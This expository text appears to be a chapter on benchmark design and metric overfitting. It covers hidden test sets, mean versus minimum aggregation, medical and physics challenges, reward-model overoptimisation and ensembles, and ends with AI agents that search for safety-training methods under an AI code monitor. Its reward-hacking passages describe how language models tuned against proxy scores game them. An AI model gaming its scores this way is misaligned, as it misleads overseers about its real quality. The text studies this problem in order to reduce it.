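Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose hiding a benchmark's content (the questions, the answers and the rules for scoring a model's outputs) and publishing its design (what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so).

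One of the main examples is face recognition testing by NIST, the American standards institute. Any company can submit an algorithm, and NIST tests them all on the same photographs under the same conditions. It often keeps the photographs secret even after the test. But it publishes its procedures and detailed results, including how often each algorithm wrongly matches photographs of two different people and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

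NIST also reports how errors differ between demographic groups, which partly makes up for the limit on what a hidden set can detect. An algorithm could fail badly on one group despite an excellent average, and readers can see this in the breakdown without NIST releasing any photographs.

Face recognition is easier to evaluate than most tasks because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, while people disagree about what counts as good reasoning in a language model. NIST also has no product to sell. Even so, Truong and colleagues rate the openness of its evaluation design as only moderate, because outsiders can see little of the specific tasks.

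The most valuable part of a public design is the evidence that scores measure what they are supposed to measure. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps its current questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict students' university grades. A similar study for a language-model benchmark would directly estimate the metric gap by comparing scores with how well the models do real work.

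Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about whether to disclose the scoring rule. They want to hide it because developers can optimise for a rule they know, as they can with Chatbot Arena's rating formula, but they also list scoring methods among the things to disclose. In the brain tumour challenge, a secret formula would have made it harder for SCAN's team to find out that flagging tumour tissue didn't improve its score, but also harder for outsiders to notice that the formula rewarded the wrong behaviour. Publishing the rule seems better on balance, because people can then spot loopholes and the organiser can close them.

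Computer security has long made the same distinction between what must be secret and what can be public. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. In a data challenge, the test questions correspond to the key. The comparison is imperfect because replacing a key takes almost no effort, while replacing a test set can take months.

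The main scientific objection to keeping test content private is that nobody else can repeat the test. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they consider protection from leaks more important, and they prefer a procedure that organisers can repeat with new questions. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) argue that whether to release the test data depends on who needs the result. They think a government choosing a company to map earthquake damage needs one decision it can trust, so an independent body should hold the test images and never release them. In a scientific contest, they would publish the correct answers after the deadline so that others can check and build on the results.

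Cioppa and colleagues also suggest a way to reuse old test data. The keeper of the hidden set first releases private images without labels for a contest, then publishes them with labels for training. Outsiders can eventually inspect all the images and labels, but the keeper runs out of private images unless someone pays for new ones.

Whoever holds a private test decides which models to run on it, and may have an interest in the result. Scale AI, for example, ranks models on private tests and also sells training data to the companies that build those models. Truong and colleagues warn that the training data may resemble the test data, which would give Scale AI's customers an advantage even if nobody intended it.

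ARC Prize takes money from AI companies too. Its policy is to name its donors, give them no access to the hidden tasks, and exclude staff with a stake in a company from decisions about testing that company's models. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result.

Its rules still favour large companies. A commercial model normally qualifies for the verified leaderboard only if its developer has revenue of more than $10 million a month. The stated reason is that having to satisfy paying customers discourages these companies from tuning their models to one benchmark. Smaller developers can post unverified scores, and the organisers may choose to check their work if it is open source. Opening the test to everyone would be fairer, but every model tested through another company's servers exposes the hidden tasks again.

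## Scoring by the mean or minimum of several proxy sets

A model that exploits a flaw in the public set does just as well on a hidden set with the same flaw. An organiser can make flaws harder to exploit by scoring every model on several proxy sets with different flaws and combining the scores into one. The usual rules for this **aggregation** are the mean and the minimum. Developers choose between the same two rules when they train a language model against several reward models, which are models trained on human preferences to score another model's answers.

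### How much averaging helps

Suppose the organiser of the tumour contest tests each model on scans from m hospitals. On the scans from hospital j, the model scores

sⱼ = q + eⱼ.

Here q is the model's true quality, and the error eⱼ is the number of points that the hospital's peculiarities add or take away. A model that looks for a scanner mark, for example, has a large positive error wherever the scans carry one. Suppose the errors average zero across models and have a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two sets. The mean score then equals q plus the mean error, whose variance is

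(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

The first term in the square brackets comes from the m separate errors, and the second from the m(m − 1) pairings between them.

With four sets and independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance falls to σ²/4, which halves the typical error. With ρ = 0.5, it falls only to 0.625σ², and the typical error shrinks by about a fifth. The table gives the typical error in points when σ is 4.

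| Number of proxy sets | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 |

When the errors on the proxy sets have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging four sets reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and no number of them reduces it more than two independent sets would. The organiser can therefore trust the winner's lead less. If the models' true quality and the noise on each set both have a standard deviation of 4 points, about half of a model's lead over the average on a single set reflects true quality. That share rises to 80% with four independent sets, but only to 62% with four correlated ones.

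Adding sets with the same flaw therefore helps little. In the earlier example, a model that relied on the scanner mark scored 85% where scans had marks and 50% where they had none, while a model that used the lungs scored 83% everywhere. If scans from all four hospitals have marks, the first model's mean is two points higher. If scans from one of the four have no marks, the first model's mean drops to 76%, below the second model's 83%.

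The formula also assumes that nobody is looking for errors to exploit. A developer who knows all four sets can search for a trick that works on all of them, and such a trick raises the correlation.

### An even model and a tuned one

Even with different flaws in each set, a developer can win on the mean by exploiting just one of them. Compare a model that does equally well on four sets with one tuned to the first:

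| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Tuned to set 1 | 98 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 80.75 | 75 |

The tuned model has the higher mean, because its 18 extra points on set 1 outweigh the 5 it loses on each of the others. The even model has the higher minimum. If models are scored by the minimum, more tuning to set 1 doesn't raise the tuned model's score. The developer can raise it only by improving the model on all three other sets.

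Whether to use the mean or the minimum depends on whether the tuned model's 98% score reflects its true accuracy. If the sets come from four equally busy hospitals and the model really is 98% accurate at the first, it makes fewer mistakes overall, and the mean picks the better model. If it scores higher there only because it relies on a scanner mark, its true accuracy may be 75% everywhere, in which case the minimum picks the better model. The minimum also makes sense if the organiser wants a model that works acceptably in every hospital, whatever its average.

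### What the minimum costs

Noise lowers the minimum score. If a model's true accuracy is the same on four independent sets and each score has a standard error of σ, the lowest of the four scores is on average 1.03σ below the true accuracy. With 250 scans per hospital and a true accuracy of 80%, σ is about 2.5 percentage points, so the expected minimum is about 77.4%.

This wouldn't matter if every model lost the same amount, but an uneven model loses less. A model with true accuracies of 79, 90, 90 and 90 almost always has its lowest score on the first set, so its expected minimum is about 79. It would usually beat the even model, although its true minimum is a point lower. The organiser can't correct for this by adding a constant to every score. Quadrupling the number of scans in each set does halve the bias. The minimum of four equally good scores is also about as noisy as the mean of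 two.

When entries are scored by their minimum, the hardest set can decide the ranking. In the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, the typical team did far worse on colon tumours than on the spleen, so a minimum over those two tasks would have left out the spleen score. In the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, ranking by the lowest of the three hospital scores would have put the CIS2216 algorithm, which had modest scores, ahead of the top five, which had negative scores at the third hospital.

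A small set can have too much influence in the same way. If three hospitals supply 1,000 scans each and a fourth supplies only 50, a model that is equally good at all four scores lowest on the small set about 43% of the time, often by several points.

The minimum also needs comparable scales, because 0.7 on one metric can't be compared directly with 75% on another. An organiser can subtract a baseline's score from each result, or divide by the spread between teams, but the choice can change who wins. The minimum also doesn't protect against a flaw that every set shares. If the scans from all four hospitals have scanner marks, the model that relies on the marks has a minimum of 85% and beats the one that relies on the lungs.

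Two other rules avoid some of these problems. The median of four scores ignores one inflated result (it gives the tuned model 75), but it also ignores one complete failure. The mean rank, which averages a model's places across the sets, needs no common scale, but it discards the size of each lead and depends on which other models are entered. Suppose A beats B on two sets out of three, which gives A the better mean rank. If two more models enter and finish behind both on those two sets but between B and A on the third, B overtakes A even though neither model's scores have changed. A team could arrange this by entering weaker copies of its own model.

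### The Dark Machines challenge

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together, usually search for one predicted particle at a time. The Dark Machines challenge sought algorithms to detect any collision that the standard model, the accepted theory of particles, can't explain. Nobody knows what such a collision would look like, so the organisers tested each algorithm on many invented possibilities. In *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge*, Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues (2021) compared six ways of combining the results and then checked the leading algorithms on secret data.

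The organisers simulated more than a billion ordinary collisions. The algorithms learned only from these, then gave each new collision an anomaly score from 0 to 1. The public test data contained 16 kinds of signal, including several forms of dark matter and pairs of supersymmetric particles. The organisers also defined four overlapping channels, which selected collisions by their energy and the particles they produced. Most signals appeared in more than one channel. Participants tried 1,048 versions of 16 methods.

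For each signal in each channel, Aarrestad and colleagues calculated an algorithm's AUC and the share of signal collisions it caught at three strict thresholds, where it wrongly flagged one in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary collisions. The strict thresholds are more relevant than the AUC because a new particle would be extremely rare, and the AUC mostly reflects how an algorithm does when it flags many ordinary collisions.

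Aarrestad and colleagues then ranked the algorithms by number of first places, number of top-five places, mean rank, mean score, median score and minimum score. A normalizing flow, which estimates how probable each collision is under the standard model, had the best AUC most often. Deep SVDD learns to map all ordinary collisions to one fixed point and scores collisions as more unusual the farther they land from it. It was among the leaders by first places but not by top-five places, which the researchers take as a sign that it was the best on a single signal but not as good overall. Combinations of the two methods rarely came first on any signal but ranked consistently high.

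None of these combinations ranked first by minimum score. At the strictest threshold, the minimum couldn't be used to rank the algorithms, because every one missed at least one signal completely and scored zero. At the next threshold, only one version scored above zero. This was partly because the smallest channel had only about 20,000 ordinary collisions for training. An algorithm that found a signal easily in a large channel but missed it in the small one still scored zero.

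To avoid this, Aarrestad and colleagues calculated how much each algorithm would help a physicist make a discovery. If a channel contains S signal collisions and B ordinary ones, the signal stands out from random variation by S/√B standard deviations. An algorithm that keeps a share ε_S of the signal and ε_B of the background multiplies this by

improvement = ε_S / √ε_B.

An algorithm that keeps 20% of the signal doubles the significance if it keeps 1% of the background (0.2 / √0.01), and multiplies it by 20 if it keeps only 0.01%. The "total improvement" for each signal is an algorithm's best result over the three thresholds and all the channels. This is somewhat generous, since an algorithm gets up to twelve tries per signal and a physicist looking for something unknown wouldn't know which one to trust.

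They chose the median over signals as the main criterion, because a single signal can determine the minimum or the maximum. Eighteen versions had a median above 2 and went on to the secret data, along with nine others for comparison. All 27 had a minimum below 1, so each would have made at least one signal harder to find.

The secret data came from the same kind of simulation, with different signals, hidden labels and some added noise. The order of the algorithms changed a lot:

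| Algorithm | Median improvement, public signals | Median improvement, secret signals |
|---|---|---|
| Flow (best on public signals) | 15.0 | 2 or less |
| Deep SVDD and flow, averaged | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| Deep SVDD and flow, "AND" version | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| Autoencoder and flow, "AND" version | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Deep SVDD and flow, "OR" version | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| Deep sets autoencoder | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Eight of the 18 selected versions kept a median above 2. Among those eight, a higher public median was associated with a slightly lower secret median (a rank correlation of about −0.3), but eight versions are too few to conclude much from this. The public median was still useful for filtering out poor algorithms, since 13 of the best 14 on the secret data had passed the cut, compared with about nine expected by chance.

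Some of the decline looks like overfitting. Participants had tried 384 versions of one method, DAGMM, and 96 of another, ALAD. Two versions of each passed the cut, and all four then fell to 2 or below. But the flow fell furthest, even though no one had run a large search for it, and Aarrestad and colleagues don't know why it fell so far. A median depends on which signals the organisers include, and the secret ones may have suited the flow less.

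The results also support their distrust of the minimum and maximum. Most algorithms had a lower minimum and a higher maximum on the secret data than on the public data, which suggests that one secret signal was unusually hard and another unusually easy. A simple autoencoder, which had failed to qualify with a public median of 0.98, had the highest minimum on the secret data.

A simplified model of the detector produced both the public and the secret data. An algorithm that had learned a quirk of that simulation could therefore do well on every signal in both sets and still fail on real collisions.

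### HappyFaces and a skill tested on one set of images

HappyFaces, released in 2022 by the company Aligned AI, tests a general skill on a single set of images. Every image in its labelled training data shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" across it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD", so the labels fit both the expression and the text. The skill is detecting both possibilities and learning a separate classifier for each, so that a person can choose the intended one.

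The algorithm also gets unlabelled images, some of which show a smiling face marked "SAD" or the reverse. The share of these conflicting images is the mix rate, and a lower rate makes the task harder. According to *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the post that announced HappyFaces, there are two measures of success:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right more than 90% of the time
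- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect algorithm gets 1

The first measure works like a minimum, since a pair of classifiers fails if one reads the words perfectly but the other can't recognise a smile. The second is a mean, and the post warns that a largely random method can reach 75% on it. For instance, two classifiers that both read the word would be right about every word and half of the expressions. Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and 0.903 on the second measure.

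Taking a minimum over two tasks and a mean over several mix rates doesn't make up for having only one kind of image. One commenter who wanted to run a contest with HappyFaces asked what would stop people from training one classifier on the top of the image, where the face is, and another on the bottom, where the word is. Aligned AI has held back a test set, but its composition is similar to the validation set's, so cropping would work equally well on it.

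One answer was to ask people not to do it. Another commenter agreed that using one's own knowledge of the features is cheating on a benchmark for general ability, but added that a customer buying a safety product would want the developer to build that knowledge in. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was meant as a toy model for catching mistakes in a deployed system that engineers with the relevant knowledge had already trained. Someone replying separately to the would-be organiser suggested holding two contests, at mix rates of 50% and 10%. That would test how well an algorithm performs with less information, but cropping would work in both.

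The contest took place in 2023 with a new set of images, under rules set out in EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023). Teams got 20,000 labelled photographs of young or old faces, each with a matching word, and about 70,000 unlabelled ones in which the word matched the face half the time. They had to classify the unlabelled faces by age. The rules banned labelling by hand, outside data and most pre-trained models, and teams had to submit their code to win a prize.

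Checking the code is a sensible way to catch tricks that don't show up in the score, but the boundary between allowed and forbidden methods is vague. A reader of EffiSciences' announcement asked whether it would count as hand labelling to pick out the parts of a permitted pre-trained model that respond to faces rather than text.

The contest also shows that performance on one set of images is weak evidence of a general skill. The organisers ran an existing method, DivDis, on their age photographs and on an easier practice set that used hair colour. It scored 97% on hair colour and only 64% on age, after training on part of the age data. The mean of the two scores is about 80%, which is not close to either.

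*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) had tested DivDis on more varied data: birds photographed over land or water, celebrity portraits, and pairs of sentences, all altered so that a misleading clue always matched the label. Cropping out a caption would not help with the sentences. To measure the general skill, an organiser could keep several such sets hidden and rank algorithms by their lowest score, after adjusting for difficulty.

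### How the rule changes medical rankings

Medical imaging contests give the best evidence of how much the aggregation rule affects a ranking. They mostly combine scores over scans within one dataset, but the choice of rule is the same for several datasets. An organiser can average each team's scores and then rank the teams, or rank the teams on each scan and then average the ranks. Either method can use the median instead of the mean.

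Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues, in *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization*, recalculated the results of segmentation contests from 2015. By varying the metric and the aggregation rule, they could change the winner in 93% of the 45 tasks. In two tasks, the original winner fell to 11th place. When they kept the metric and changed only the aggregation rule, the winner stayed the same in 67% of tasks for the Dice score but in only 24% for the Hausdorff distance.

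The difference between the two metrics fits what we would expect from taking a minimum. Dice depends on every voxel. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the model's outline and the expert's, so one stray voxel can determine a scan's score. A common variant, the 95% Hausdorff distance, ignores the most extreme gaps. In one contest, the algorithm that ranked last of ten on the original distance ranked first on the variant (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018, *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*).

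These changes don't show that any of the rules is wrong. Half of the tasks that Maier-Hein and colleagues surveyed had 20 test cases or fewer, and when leading teams are nearly tied on so few scans, almost any change can reorder them. When Maier-Hein and colleagues redrew the test cases at random many times, the winner kept first place in only 21% of the tasks, even with the mean Dice score.

In the same check, rankings were significantly more stable when the organiser used the mean rather than the median, and when the organiser averaged the scores before ranking the teams. This is a good reason to prefer the mean when scans differ mainly by chance. But stable rankings don't show that the mean protects against tuning, because a team that has exploited one set will come first just as reliably.

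A mean is also easy to manipulate if teams can leave scans out. In 2015, 17% of the algorithms lacked results for some test cases. Reinke and colleagues found that a quarter of the losing algorithms would have come first if their teams had withheld every result with a Dice score below 0.5, which they think a person could spot by eye. For 11% of the losing algorithms, withholding the worst 5% of results would have been enough. The minimum would be even more vulnerable, since a team can remove its lowest score by leaving out one scan. Organizers can prevent this by giving every missing result the worst possible value.

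### Hiding the weights

About 40% of the organisers Reinke and colleagues consulted did not publish their full ranking scheme before the contest. Some withheld it for a good reason, to stop teams from overfitting to it. But an organiser who chooses the scheme after seeing the results can pick one that makes a rival lose.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives an economic argument for hiding part of the rule. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. One task is easier for the worker, but only the worker knows which. If pay is a published weighted sum of the results, the worker neglects the harder task. The employer can instead announce two possible sets of weights, one favouring each task, and toss a coin to choose between them. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks to be paid reasonably well either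 way.

Truong and colleagues apply this to AI leaderboards, where the organiser would publish the individual metrics but hide their weights. Suppose there are two proxy sets, and the organiser will weight them either 80/20 or 20/80:

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Score if set 1 gets 80% | Score if set 2 gets 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Tuned to set 1 | 98 | 65 | 91.4 | 71.6 | 81.5 |

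Hiding the weights makes the tuned model's score less certain but leaves its expected score the same as under published equal weights. A company that would suffer badly from a poor score might choose the even model, but a contestant who cares only about first place might still choose the tuned one. If the strongest rival will score 85, the even model is sure to lose, while the tuned one has a 50% chance of winning. Hidden weights may therefore fail to discourage tuning in a contest with one big prize.

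Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme beats any hidden one if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker's aversion to risk is too weak, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort. Even when secrecy works, the worker bears more risk, and the employer has to pay for it. The coin toss is the better choice when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measurements contain little noise.

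Their comparison covers only pay schemes that are weighted sums after the coin toss. It excludes the minimum, which can reward balance without secrecy. A team's lowest score on any set equals the lowest weighted average of its scores under any choice of weights. A published rule of scoring by the minimum therefore gives every team the result it would get from its least favourable weights, whatever its attitude to risk.

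### Drawing hidden tasks at random

Weighting the proxy sets can't help with abilities that none of them covers. In *Strategic Evaluation*, written for NeurIPS 2026, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask how an evaluator could encourage developers to work on those abilities too. They assume that the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and that the developer may know others.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society. They propose that the evaluator wait until the model is finished, then score it on one task drawn at random from the evaluator's own set. The developer's best response is to maximise the expected score over all the tasks it believes might come up. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, so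 the evaluator benefits when the developer overestimates the range of possible tasks.

The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π).

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. TV is the total variation distance between μ, the real importance of each task, and π, the developer's belief about the draw. It equals the share of weight that the developer puts on the wrong tasks. The guarantee is loose. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the developer misplaces 10% of the weight, it limits the loss only to 40 points.

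A random draw doesn't discourage uneven models either. If a developer knows the test will be one of four equally likely sets, the tuned model from the earlier example still has the higher expected score, 80.75 to 80. The draw is equivalent to a mean over the tasks the developer expects. It broadens the developer's effort only if those include tasks that aren't on any published list.

Truong and colleagues say that an evaluator could remove the incentive to game entirely only by using tasks that cover every ability that matters, an ideal they say no real evaluator can reach. Their own proposal reduces the incentive, but it becomes less effective with repeated use. Drawing k tasks per round makes the score less noisy, with a variance of about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores between tasks. But it also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. After t rounds, the limit on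 the loss has grown to 4B × kt / (kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and eight draws per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds.

The evaluator can correct the tests by finding out what they have missed, for example from users' complaints, and adding new tasks. Truong and colleagues simulated this with results from 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator 90 tasks that covered only four of them. The loss grew steadily over 200 rounds without corrections, but with them it rose at first and then declined, and faster corrections kept it lower. The simulated developer always responded exactly as the theory assumes, so the simulation checks the mathematics but doesn't show how real companies behave.

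They also derive a rule for the best number of tasks per round, roughly σ√(rN), where r is the rate of correction. With N = 400 tasks, r = 0.1 and a standard deviation σ of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule gives about three. A score based on three tasks would have a standard error of 0.23, which is far too noisy to rank good models. The rule gives too little weight to noise to be much use for a leaderboard.

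Corrections are also slow in practice. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, Stanford's public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

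## Tuning language models against proxy scores, with a held-out check

In the tumour contest, the organiser has to follow patients for two years to learn whether a higher score helped anyone. Researchers who study language models can observe overfitting to a metric much faster, because they can pick a goal that a computer can score. They treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They train smaller proxy reward models on labels from the gold model, tune a language model to score well with a proxy, and check its answers with the gold model. They never tune against the gold model, so it serves as the control.

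### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results, then optimised a language model against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

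To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the KL divergence, which grows as the answers become less typical of the original model. If an answer beats a share u of the original model's answers, best-of-n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to appear. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 3.6 for the best of 100 answers. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

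- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

In the first formula, α is how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β is how quickly the gains shrink with further optimisation. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 standard deviations above the original model, and reaching it requires picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Falling back to zero would require picking the best of about 200 billion, so best-of-n would run out of computing power long before its gains disappeared. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With both methods, the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall.

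Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Best-of-n does not train on particular prompts, so its proxy scores should be just as high on new prompts. The fall in the gold score is therefore due to overfitting to the metric, and scoring a hidden set of prompts with the same proxy would not reveal it.

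Tuning against a larger proxy produced a higher gold score, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from tuning because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the language model for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

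They link α to regressional Goodhart and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The fall suggests that tuning had made the answers too different from the proxy's training data for its training to still apply. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

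The gold model is itself a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the model's scores and what people want. The general pattern has held up in other settings, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's ratings as the gold score, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that tune directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

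### How far a given amount of data can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. However the developer uses them, the gain in gold score is at most

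σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit. For best-of-n, K is roughly ln n − 1, so the number of answers worth sampling grows at most about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. With the smallest proxy, the fits for √(ln M) and ln M are too close to tell which is right (they explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation), but both are far better than the fits for M or √M. Under either rule, a developer with little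 data should stop early.

### Combining five reward models

A developer can also tune against several proxies at once, hoping that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. In half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the gold model's verdicts, because human annotators disagree about that often. They compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and an uncertainty-weighted score:

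score = mean − λ × variance.

The last rule lowers the score of answers on which the reward models disagree. In the earlier example of an even model and one tuned to a single set, the tuned model's mean was 0.75 points higher, but any λ above 0.008 would put the even model ahead.

With best-of-n on up to 12,500 answers, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score) beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean showed overoptimisation, when the labels were noisy.

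Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when they tuned against the mean, but only by about 20% when they tuned against the uncertainty-weighted score. Tuning against the mean had evidently favoured answers that only some of the five models overrated.

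### Mistakes that all the reward models make

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion, using human preferences instead of a gold model's verdicts. They trained five base models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for every task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two reward models from different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Ordinary test accuracy therefore did not show how differently the reward models would behave once someone optimised against them.

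The researchers then combined five reward models at a time and used a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries of Reddit posts selected with a single reward model beat the untuned model's 85.3% of the time. Using five reward models from one base model raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different base models raised it to 90%. Averaging the five scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was worse overall.

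This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, who found the minimum safer than the mean. The difference may arise because their small reward models, trained on partly wrong labels, made many individual mistakes, which the minimum is good at filtering out. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for their smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

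No combination rule helped with mistakes that all five ensemble members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors easier to avoid.

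The researchers also found more overoptimisation when the judge was PaLM 2, a separate language model, than when it was their larger reward model. They had trained the larger reward model on the same preferences as the smaller ones, while PaLM 2 was not trained on those preferences. A control trained on the same data as the proxy can share its mistakes.

Later designs mostly reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one language model several small scoring layers and uses the lowest score. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), others average the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, or divide one reward model into specialised parts. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does without a separate reward model. It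 trains several copies of the language model on different parts of the data, derives a reward from how much more likely each copy makes an answer than the original did, and uses the lowest reward. Ensemble members that share a base model are the most likely to share its mistakes, so these designs may lose some of the protection that ensembles offer.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without outside information, a developer can't detect mistakes shared by all the judges in an ensemble by comparing their scores. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by 10 points. The scores would be the same if long answers really were 10 points better and the judges were right. Disagreement between judges reveals only the mistakes they don't share, so it can be low even when the ensemble is badly wrong.

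The developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality, which will have errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this measure looks just like a mistake shared by all the judges. They propose using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact answer-checker and a separate judge. An error shared by all the judges appears when they are compared with either measure, while each measure's own noise averages out. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice for the two measures, because their errors probably aren't independent.

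### AI agents that search for safety training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the tuning to AI agents. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small open models to avoid ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and saw the resulting score. The agents shared their results and code.

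Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a method closes 90%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary mean is 53%, the minimum is 10%, and the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. Raising the weakest result from 10% to 20% would increase the geometric mean by about a quarter of its value, while raising the strongest from 90% to 100% would increase it by less than 4%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. The geometric mean pushes a search towards the weakest benchmark, as the minimum does, but still gives some credit for progress on the others.

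The agents never saw the test questions. They submitted trained models rather than answers, which ruled out simple attacks such as wacky boosting. An AI monitor read each method's code before training and rejected any use of benchmark data or of a stronger model's answers. Another check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

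Chen and colleagues report that the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure, and that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking).

### How much of the improvement was real

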